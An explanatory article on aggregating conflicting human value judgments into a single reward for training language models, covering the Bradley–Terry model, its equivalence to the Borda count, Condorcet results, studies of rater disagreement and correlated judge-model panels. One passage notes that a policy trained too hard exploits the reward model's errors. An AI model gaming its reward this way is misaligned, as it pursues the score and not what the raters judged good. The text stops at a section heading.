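# Aggregating conflicting human value judgments into one reward signal

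## How do many people's judgments become one reward?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text. This makes it fluent, but it doesn't make it follow instructions or keep it from inventing facts, so developers train it further. The model writes answers, each answer gets a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely.

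A program can often check a sum or a piece of code and assign the reward. Most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way, so the reward comes, directly or indirectly, from human judgments about which answers are good. People disagree about this, mildly over summaries and deeply over ethics. Training still needs a single number for each answer, so some method has to turn the conflicting judgments into that number.

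Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision, has dealt with problems like this since the eighteenth century. Researchers had already begun to apply it to language models when a workshop on the subject met in Berkeley in December 2023. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024), a position paper that drew on the workshop's discussions, set out an agenda for this work. It argued that training on feedback from diverse people already aggregates their preferences, but opaquely, and that developers should choose the aggregation method deliberately.

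The choice matters when, for example, a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to move a parent into a care home against the parent's wishes. Answer P is that the move is permissible, answer D is that it is wrong, and answer N is an account of the considerations on both sides, with no verdict. What reward should each answer get?

### From comparisons to a reward

Few people could say whether a response deserves 6.1 points or 7.4, but most could say whether they prefer it to another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that fact. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control, and its components do appear to come from all three.

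One part is the *policy*, the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. If you asked a model the care-home question a hundred times, you might get N seventy times and P thirty times. Another part is the *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the *scalar reward*.

The process starts with choices made by *raters*, the people whose judgments of answers are used in training. In the early experiments reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes the classic version of the pipeline, which was used to make OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the system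 to imitate. Raters then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into all its possible pairs, so a ranking of nine answers yielded 36 comparisons.

Getting from comparisons to numbers takes an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, on which the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z, given prompt x, depends only on the difference between their rewards:

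Pr(y preferred to z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

With equal rewards the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = average over all comparisons of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

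If the network scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other, that comparison adds 0.31 to the total loss before averaging; if it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower, the comparison adds 1.31. When raters disagree about the same pair, no rewards can fit all of them, and minimizing the loss produces a compromise. If 51% choose y, 49% choose z, and there are no other answers, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is log(51/49), or about 0.04.

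The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the rewards have no natural zero. (Ouyang's team shifted theirs so that the answers written by raters averaged 0.) The reward function r takes the prompt and the answer as inputs, but not the person judging, so the reward it gives an answer can't vary from rater to rater.

In the last step the developer trains the policy to earn high reward while staying near its starting point:

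maximise: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the policy before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. It is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the answer to π₀'s. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a policy trained too hard to raise its score ends up exploiting the model's errors. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

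If the policy could take any shape at all, the best one would have a simple form, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give in their survey of the field:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

The reward gap, divided by β, appears in an exponent. If two answers start out equally likely and their reward gap is 0.04, as in the 51–49 split, then with β at 1 the favoured answer ends up with 51% of the probability, matching the raters' split. With the same judgments and reward model but β at 0.01, it ends up with 98%.

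(Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as a recasting of RLHF, adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves.)

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's raters were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia who had passed a screening test that partly measured agreement with the researchers. The researchers also wrote the raters' instructions, which involved further value judgments. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Even this small, selected and coached group agreed only about 73% of the time. The team concluded that no system can be aligned to everyone's preferences at once, and doubted that the average rater's preference is always the right target when raters disagree.

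### Rubrics and written principles

Comparisons are one way for human judgment to enter the reward. Developers also write their standards down and let a language model apply them.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually weighted and often specific to one prompt. A *judge model*, itself a language model, scores the answer on each criterion, and a formula combines the scores into one reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the rest of training as typically the same as in RLHF, with the same kind of penalty for drifting. A rubric for the care-home question might include "acknowledges the parent's right to decide" and "does not take sides on a contested moral question". Whoever writes the second criterion decides between P and N before any judge model reads an answer.

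Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained one small open model on medical and scientific questions with rubric rewards from five judge models. Changing only the judge made the scores vary substantially.

Written principles are more general, since they apply to every prompt. In constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a language model reads a prompt, two candidate answers, and some principles from a list called the constitution. Its probability of choosing one answer over the other then replaces a rater's choice in the training data for a reward model. A current example of a constitution is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. The document describes its role in training as crucial, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the constitution's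 uses include ranking responses. Anthropic treats it as the final authority, and any other training of the model should be consistent with it.

Written standards mostly move the aggregation problem rather than solve it. People who disagree about care homes will also disagree about which principles belong on the list, and two principles that everyone accepts can still favour different answers.

Using a single number as the reward is extremely convenient. In the final stage of InstructGPT's training, the model answered 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the procedure needed one immediate signal for whether to make each answer more or less likely. With two numbers, say one for respecting the parent's autonomy and one for keeping the parent safe, the procedure couldn't tell which way to adjust an answer that gained on one and lost on the other until somebody decided how to weigh them, which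 would combine them into one number again. But a scalar reward ranks all answers on a single scale from worse to better, whether or not the raters' combined judgments form such a ranking.

### The vocabulary of voting

Back to the care home. Suppose 100 raters each rank all three answers by which one they would want a chatbot to give. (That can differ from their own moral view. Someone may think the move permissible and still want the chatbot to lay out both sides.) The full collection of rankings is called a *profile*, and in this one the raters fall into two camps:

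- 51 raters rank P first, N second and D last.
- 49 raters rank N first, D second and P last.

A *majority* prefers one answer to another if more than half of the raters rank it higher. Three answers make three pairs:

| Pair | Raters for the winner | Raters for the loser |
|---|---|---|
| P against N | 51 for P | 49 for N |
| P against D | 51 for P | 49 for D |
| N against D | 100 for N | 0 for D |

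A majority prefers P to each of the other answers, which makes P the *Condorcet winner*, but 49 people rank it last. N loses to P by two votes, and nobody ranks it last. Every rater prefers N to D, so N must rank above D under any rule that respects *unanimity*, which means ranking one answer above another whenever everyone prefers it.

Some reasonable rules select P here, some select N, and some select a lottery between them. All of them represent the profile accurately, but they reflect different views about what a narrow majority is entitled to.

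A profile can also lack a Condorcet winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Majorities that run in a circle like this form a *Condorcet cycle*, and they can do so even though each voter's own ranking is perfectly consistent. Three standard voting rules then crown three different winners:

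- The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. (This is the rule to which Bradley–Terry reward models turn out to be closely related.)
- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and passes its votes on. A wins.
- Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's win over B. B wins.

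Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. The 49 might be appalled by P or barely mind it, and the profile would be the same. If each rater's satisfaction with an answer were a known number, a *utility*, a *welfare function* could combine those numbers into one social value, for instance by taking their sum, product or minimum. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both answers have the same sum, but the even spread has a higher product (with two people, 4 against 3) and a higher minimum. So even if everyone's utilities were fully known, choosing a welfare function would still require a moral judgment about how much one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

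The position paper proposed making this choice explicit in the training pipeline. A jury would rank each set of answers instead of a single rater, a stated rule would merge the jury's rankings, and the reward model would train on the merged ranking. A variant trains a model to predict each person's ratings and merges the predictions.

### Where training departs from an election

Combining many people's judgments into one reward is similar enough to voting that two centuries of voting theory are relevant, but some of the theorems don't apply because the analogy is imperfect.

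An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a chatbot can answer the care-home question in indefinitely many ways, of which P, D and N are only three. Each voter typically gets to judge the whole list, whereas a rater sees a handful of answers to a handful of prompts. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that the outputs differ too. An election has to name a winner, while a reward model has to score any possible answer, as if an election had to rate both the current candidates and anyone who might stand in future. Halpern and colleagues add that the reward model must extrapolate to answers nobody compared, prompts nobody chose for rating, and people nobody asked.

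It also matters whether the reward model or the policy is evaluated. Users interact only with the policy, and a reward model with every property a voting theorist could want may still produce a policy that lacks them, as the jump from 51% to 98% suggests. But unlike an election for a single office, a policy can give different answers on different occasions, and Conitzer and colleagues note that fairness might count against always giving the same answer to a controversial question.

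The most serious gap is probably that the data is thin. A real pipeline never collects all 100 care-home rankings. For InstructGPT, only one contractor labelled each comparison in most cases, because of cost. If one rater drawn at random from the 100 compares P with N, the dataset records one choice, which is P with probability 0.51 and N with probability 0.49. The reward model infers everything else from other raters' choices on other prompts.

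## Is disagreement between raters error, and do more judges remove it?

Suppose the 100 raters in the care-home example split 51 to 49 between P, which calls the move permissible, and N, which lays out both sides. Perhaps every rater is unsure and picks P with probability 0.51. Or perhaps 51 people firmly want P, 49 firmly want N, and all of them would answer the same way next week. The counts are the same in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry loss gives the same reward gap, about 0.04.

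A developer's next step depends on why the raters disagree. If there is a right answer and raters make mistakes about it, combining their choices is a way to estimate that answer. More raters, or more careful ones, make the estimate more accurate, and the outvoted lose nothing because they wanted the right answer too. If the raters want different things, adding more of them only measures the split more precisely. A poll of 100 people finds 51% for P, give or take 10 points, and a poll of 10,000 finds 51%, give or take 1. Someone still has to make the political choice of what the other 49% are owed.

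Standard training treats disagreement between raters as error by default. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons implicitly treats differing feedback as noisy evidence of one true preference.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The error reading has a famous theorem behind it, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes between two answers, under three premises:

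- One of the answers is correct.
- Each voter picks the correct one with the same probability p, which is above one half.
- The voters err independently of each other.

Then a majority of an odd-sized group is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For n voters the chance is

Pr(majority right) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than n/2

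where C(n, i) counts the ways to choose i voters out of n. Take p = 0.6. With three voters, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 65% of the time. With nine voters it is right 73% of the time, and with 101 voters 98%. If p is 0.4 instead, the arithmetic runs in reverse, and 101 voters get it right only 2% of the time.

The premises also determine how likely a narrow majority is to be right. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power of its margin in votes. For p = 0.6 and a vote of 51 to 49, that is 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. For a vote of 60 to 40, it is 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1. A developer who applied the theorem to the care home and found 60 raters for P and 40 for N would therefore have to conclude that the 40 were almost certainly mistaken.

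That conclusion seems absurd, and the mistake is to assume that one of the answers is correct. The raters said which answer they would want a chatbot to give, and the 40 who want N aren't wrong about what they want. Without a correct answer, p is undefined, so we can't ask whether it exceeds one half.

Someone who thinks that moral questions do have correct answers can keep this premise, but then the other two become hard to defend. Nobody has an answer key that would show whether raters beat a coin on contested moral questions, and people who share a country, a religion or a profession don't judge independently. (Moral questions do often have factual parts, such as whether the parent would be safer in the home. On those parts estimation makes perfectly good sense.)

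### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often raters disagree in two ordinary chatbot datasets that had previously been public only with the raters' labels merged. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The team set aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Raters still disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

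The team then read samples of the disputed pairs and coded the causes. A pair can have several, and these were the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Error in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
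| Safety | 16% | 0% |

So most of these disagreements aren't mistakes, and most aren't moral conflicts either. People really do differ in how much they like short answers, for example, but this is easy to accommodate because a user can ask for one.

Reward models trained on the merged labels scored the two answers in a pair almost as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. One model, which predicted helpfulness on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, scored them 1.57 points apart where raters agreed on the better answer and 1.34 points apart where some raters strongly preferred one answer and some the other.

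The small share of moral conflict may partly reflect the answers raters were given to compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, people chose among a default model's answer and three answers that the researchers had picked to differ in values, for instance from secular to traditional. People's choices varied widely in every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

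Most preference datasets take their candidate answers from models like these. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled answers contained none that leaned traditional, or none that put economic and physical security first. A rater who wants such an answer can't choose it, so the dataset records agreement, or disagreement about length. Asking one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The team used this method to build a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, including more than 2,500 sets of answers that at least ten people judged.

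Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) looked for value disagreement directly in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They had 1,500 people born in 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models. In some conversations, participants had to raise a topic that was controversial in their own community. They scored each answer from 1 to 100, and the dataset links each score to the participant's profile. In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. The average rating for whether value alignment itself mattered was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. But participants wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom scored the same answer.

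In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale up to 100. Features of the prompts, such as a risk to children, accounted for about 27% of the variance in ratings. Traits of the raters, such as education, politics and experience of online abuse, accounted for 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included trait interactions.

Two people with the same schooling and politics can consistently disagree about harm for reasons that no questionnaire picks up, so the disagreement that those traits don't explain isn't necessarily noise. Checking whether it is requires asking the same people again.

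### Asking the same people twice

It helps to think of a rating as a sum:

rating = what raters share + this rater's lasting difference + noise on the day

Averaging one rating from each of many raters cancels the last two terms together, which hides how large each one is. Averaging repeated ratings from a single rater cancels only the noise.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the noise is large enough that it must be dealt with before any question of aggregation. In PRISM they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by 15 points or more. One person scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team examined 44 such contradictions about word-for-word identical exchanges and attributed 25 to people having no real opinion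 and 14 to people forming one on the spot from whatever stood out at the time.

Their headline figure for PluriHarms, 36% inconsistent, is less convincing. It covers seven pairs of similar prompts, but the team judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them, so a 15-point gap between their ratings may not be a contradiction. In the three equivalent pairs, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points, which is still a lot.

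The same team found that inconsistent raters also saw less harm, by 13 points on average, and that leaving them out changed the outcome as well as the precision, reversing the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. They take this as a sign that the noise skews ratings in one direction. That may be right, but a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so some of the link between inconsistency and lower scores could be an artefact of the scale.

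Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, which repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies included 52 people who had answered enough questions, over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Every session presented six of the comparisons twice, with the layout shuffled to disguise the repeats.

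One of these comparisons split the answers 53 to 47, almost exactly like the care-home raters. Yet each person gave their own more frequent answer 86% of the time on average. If they had all answered by tossing a coin, that figure would have been about 59% over twenty repetitions. On the three comparisons that nearly everyone judged alike, the figure was above 99%. People were least consistent when their own apparent priorities rated the two patients nearly equal. They also took longer over the answers that broke their pattern, so those answers don't look careless.

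One result in the study does not favour stable values. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session and used it to predict the person's choice on every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, not much more than the 73% for models of two different people. But part of the inconsistency comes from fitting models to so little data, because models of an artificial participant who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89% of pairs.

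Other findings point to a similar mixture. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites work on four labelling tasks in which people were inconsistent about 25% of the time. Among experts, the lasting part of disagreement can be easy to see. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated a model's mental-health answers on a five-point scale. One expert gave 170 answers a 4 for respecting professional boundaries, and another gave 163 of those same answers a 2. Errors around a shared standard wouldn't be so consistent. These two experts were applying different standards, and adding more raters wouldn't show which of them was right.

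I think raters answer hard moral questions somewhat inconsistently, but this noise is far too small to explain the disagreement between them. Repeating questions and giving clearer instructions can reduce the noise, but the lasting differences will remain.

### The same verdict on different grounds

People who agree on a verdict may have different reasons for it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people and seven language models judge each of 500 short moral cases from an existing benchmark. For many of the cases, people and models also picked their reasons from a fixed list. The three strongest models matched the human majority's verdict on 88 to 89% of cases.

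The models' reasons matched people's less well. In one case, someone who has to pay at a toll booth offers the excuse "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the cases about duties and excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, while the strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. People also appealed to promise-keeping far more than the models did.

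A reward built on verdicts alone can't penalise this difference, which may show up later in a case where the two grounds lead to different verdicts. People also overlapped little with each other in the moral principles they cited, while the models overlapped much more. On everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.69 among the strongest models and 0.42 among the people, where 1 means identical choices. The study's evidence is limited because all the raters came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, and because the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

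### Nine judges that count as two

That similarity is a problem for a popular way to handle unreliable judge models, which is to ask several and take the majority or the average. In 2024, Verga and colleagues argued for this approach after finding that panels of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. Developers hope that models from different companies make different mistakes, as the jury theorem requires.

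How far they fall short depends on the correlation of their errors. Suppose each judge's error has variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation φ. The average of k judges then has an error variance of s² · (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. For n independent judges it would be s² / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

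Nine judges count as nine when φ is 0 and as one when φ is 1. When φ is 0.44, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.44 = 4.52, so nine judges count as 1.99. A hundred judges would count as 2.24, and adding more could never raise the count above 1/0.44, or about 2.27.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured φ for nine models released in 2024 or 2025 by seven developers. Three of the tests, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, ask how short statements relate, such as whether one follows from another. Each question has labels from 100 people, and the majority label counts as correct. A fourth test, RewardBench, asks which of two chatbot answers is better and has a fixed answer key. Kohli also simulated how the panel would have scored if the judges had the same individual weaknesses but made their errors independently.

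| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Using models from different developers barely helped, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of models from the same developer. Having the judges reason step by step slightly increased the correlation. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel. These results are consistent with those of Verga's team, which, as Kohli notes, compared panels with the average judge. A panel can easily do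 better than its average member and still do worse than its best one, though identifying the best one requires an answer key.

On the three tests with human labels, a judge that sides with 45 people against 55 counts as wrong, so part of the correlated error is a reading that many people share. Such readings can't explain all of it, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and about two on RewardBench. Kohli didn't test moral questions. If the pattern holds for them, nine judge models asked about the care home would bring roughly two points of view, and a unanimous verdict would be weak evidence that people agree.

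Shu (2026) replies in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* that a count of effective votes can miss gains in accuracy on particular questions. Seven judge models voted on whether 3,241 pieces of code were correct. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fraction of the code's tests. The effective number of votes didn't measurably change, but accuracy rose by 11 points on the questions that the panel had decided 4 to 3. Accuracy didn't change on the other questions, because changing one vote can't overturn a lead of three or more.

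Replacing a judge on the winning side with the tests, only in those close votes, raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. The tests alone scored 87.6%, so the improvement came from a different kind of evidence and owed little to the panel. Code provides that evidence because a program either passes a test or fails it, but there is no comparable test for the care-home question when a panel splits 4 to 3.

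### Leaving out what the judges dispute

Another way to handle disagreement between judges is to ignore the answers they disagree on. Liu and colleagues found that the choice of judge changes the trained model, and built a method that does this with two judges. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and both judges rate each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric. Training normally makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. When the two ratings of an answer are too far apart (more than 1.2 points in the medical runs), the method replaces its reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers, so training makes that answer neither more nor less likely.

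The method improved scores on the medical benchmark. Training on a plain average of two judges' ratings gave a score of 0.307, between the scores from training on either judge alone (0.296 and 0.338). Dropping the disputed answers, about 5% of the total, raised it to 0.347. The best version used another pair of judges and gave extra weight to the more confident one. It scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. On science questions, the gain was too small to be statistically significant.

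The medical result is also sensitive to the threshold. In a trial on 1,000 of the benchmark's prompts, a stricter threshold that dropped 14% of answers left the model scoring lower than before training. The team chose its threshold using prompts from the same benchmark, so the reported gain may be slightly too high.

If one of two judges has misread a dosage, discarding the answer is sensible. What happens if they differ over values? Suppose the model writes eight answers to the care-home question, and the judges rate them as follows:

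- Three answers say P. One judge gives them 5 and the other gives them 2.
- Three answers say N. Both judges give them 4.
- Two answers are evasive waffle. Both judges give them 2.

Under plain averaging N earns 4, P earns 3.5 and the waffle earns 2, so continued training favours N over P. If the disputed answers are dropped, training still encourages N and discourages the waffle, but it pushes P in neither direction. Once the model stops producing the waffle, every N scores exactly the group average and every P has been moved to that average, so the reward stops changing the model. How often the model ends up giving P or N then depends mostly on its tendencies before this training began. That might be an acceptable default, but no one chose it, and it favours whatever the earlier training data happened to contain.

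Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could also discard cases in which one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the other misses. In value disputes, it probably errs more often by keeping cases it should drop. The filter reacts only to disagreement between judge models, and in Kohli's main test the spread of the judges' votes correlated only weakly (0.30) with the spread of human labels. When people are split but both judges agree, the filter keeps the case, and training pushes the model towards the judges' shared view at full strength.

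## Which voting rule does a reward model apply?

When raters who want different things compare answers, they are in effect voting, and fitting one reward to their choices combines their votes. The Bradley–Terry loss used to fit the reward already amounts to a voting rule, so the developer never has to pick one. That rule is a version of the Borda count, a points system that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century.

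An answer's *Borda score* is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn rival, averaged over raters. Of the 100 care-home raters, 51 ranked P (permissible) first, N (both sides) second and D (wrong) third, while 49 ranked N first, D second and P third. Since 49% of raters prefer N to P and all of them prefer N to D, N scores (0.49 + 1) / 2 = 0.745. P scores 0.51 and D scores 0.245. N has the highest score, although a majority of raters prefers P to either alternative.

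### Why rewards follow Borda scores

The proof assumes plenty of data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, independently of the others. It covers k answers to one prompt, with every pair compared equally often. Here p(y, z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z, and B(y), the Borda score of y, is the average of p(y, z) over the other k − 1 answers z.

Up to a constant factor, the Bradley–Terry loss is

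L = −Σ [p(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + p(z, y) · log σ(r(z) − r(y))], summed over all pairs

Now raise r(y) slightly and see how the loss changes. The slope of −log σ(t) is σ(t) − 1, so in the pair {y, z} the first term changes at the rate p(y, z) · (σ(r(y) − r(z)) − 1). The second changes at the rate (1 − p(y, z)) · σ(r(y) − r(z)). Most of this cancels when the two are added, leaving

∂L/∂r(y) = Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)], summed over every rival z

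At the minimum this derivative is zero for every answer, which gives the first-order condition:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y, z) = (k − 1) · B(y)

So the fitted rewards can get individual comparisons wrong, but each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one.

The last step shows that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. We add ½ to both sides because σ(0) = ½ is the predicted result of comparing y with itself. The left side then becomes F(r(y)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all k answers, including y. F is the same function for every answer and always increases with t. Since F(r(y)) = (k − 1) · B(y) + ½, one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

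Solving the condition for the care home gives rewards of 0.71 for N, 0 for P and −0.80 for D. The predictions that follow from them are some way off:

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| N against P | 49% | 67% |
| P against D | 51% | 69% |
| N against D | 100% | 82% |

With only P and N in the data, P's reward is 0.04 higher than N's. Adding D, which everybody ranks below N, puts N's reward 0.71 above P's. If all three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained policy then gives N 99.9% of the time. Whether a voting rule should let a third option affect the ranking of two others is central to Arrow's theorem, the subject of the next section.

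The proof works only if the loss has a minimum. If everyone preferred one answer to all the others, raising its reward would always lower the loss, so no finite reward would be best. The standard condition for a minimum is that a chain of preferences leads from any answer to any other, with each preference held by at least one rater. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) restates this condition. The care home example meets it because, although nobody prefers D to N, some raters prefer D to P and others prefer P to N. Developers can also guarantee a minimum by adding a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the Borda order.

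Parts of this result date to the late 1920s, when Ernst Zermelo introduced the model. Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts. Halpern and colleagues find the first-order condition in Zermelo's work, but Zermelo and several successors assumed that the choices really came from such a model. The proof above doesn't need that assumption, so it covers raters in two fixed camps. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the result in nearly this form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009).

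In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought this result to RLHF and proved it for any *hidden context*, their term for whatever affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity and the rater's instructions, when half of the data is judged for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness.

Real datasets don't contain every pair equally often. In the version that Halpern and colleagues prove, the rival is drawn from whatever distribution supplied the answers for comparison. For the care home, if a share q of those answers say D, then N's score exceeds P's by 0.5q − 0.01 (counting a comparison between identical answers as a tie). N wins if D makes up more than 2% of the sampled answers, and P wins if it makes up less, even though the raters' opinions are the same in both cases. A language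 model usually writes the candidate answers, so how often it produces each one affects which answer wins.

### Majority labels make P the winner

Before fitting a reward model, many developers collect several judgments of each pair, keep the majority's choice as the label and discard the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule the model applies.

The theorem still applies, but every p(y, z) is now 1 or 0, so an answer's score is the share of its rivals that it beats by majority. This ranking method is the *Copeland rule*. P beats both rivals, N beats one and D beats none, so P wins. P now never loses, so this fit does need the penalty on large rewards. A lead of two votes counts as much as a unanimous vote, and if two of the 51 who prefer P to N switched, N would win.

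P must win more than two-thirds of its labels to overtake N, which takes about 460 raters per pair if they are drawn at random from a large population with the same split. With three raters per pair, the majority label favours P over N 51.5% of the time, barely more than with one rater, and N still wins. Pipelines with one or a few raters per comparison, like InstructGPT's, therefore stay close to Borda when opinion is this evenly split.

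### Is Borda a good rule for this?

N wins under Borda because of where the raters rank D. The 51 raters who prefer P to N rank the two next to each other, so each puts P one point ahead. The other 49 rank D between N and P, so each puts N two points ahead. N therefore gains 98 points over P from the second group and loses 51 from the first.

This is reasonable if the number of places between two answers indicates how much a rater cares. It also favours answers that most people can accept, such as N, which is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. That seems an advantage over a rule that lets 51% of raters decide the outcome, when a chatbot gives the same answer to people on both sides of a moral dispute.

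Critics usually object that such a rule rewards blandness, because an answer that everyone finds passable can beat one that many people love and many others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this in a small simulation in which half the population valued certain options very highly and the other half found them worthless. Those options had the highest average value, but the learned reward followed the Borda count and was lower for them. Similarly, a user who wants a chatbot's frank opinion on the care home may get a list of considerations instead, because the list offends nobody.

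Their other example concerns students who need information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from richer families and would slightly prefer to read about something else, so the reward for grant information falls even though a minority badly needs it. With only two options, no others can be ranked between them to indicate how much anyone cares, so Borda reduces to majority rule.

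Defenders of majority rule have a more basic complaint, which is that Borda can reject an answer that a majority prefers to every alternative. The mathematician Donald Saari has argued at length that Borda is nonetheless the better rule. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* replies to both his objections to majority rule and his positive case. That dispute remains open, but it assumes a fixed list of candidates. In RLHF the list is an accident of sampling, and whether D happens to be on it often enough can decide between P and N. This looks like a more serious weakness than blandness. (Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, which a later section takes up.)

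### Near-duplicate answers

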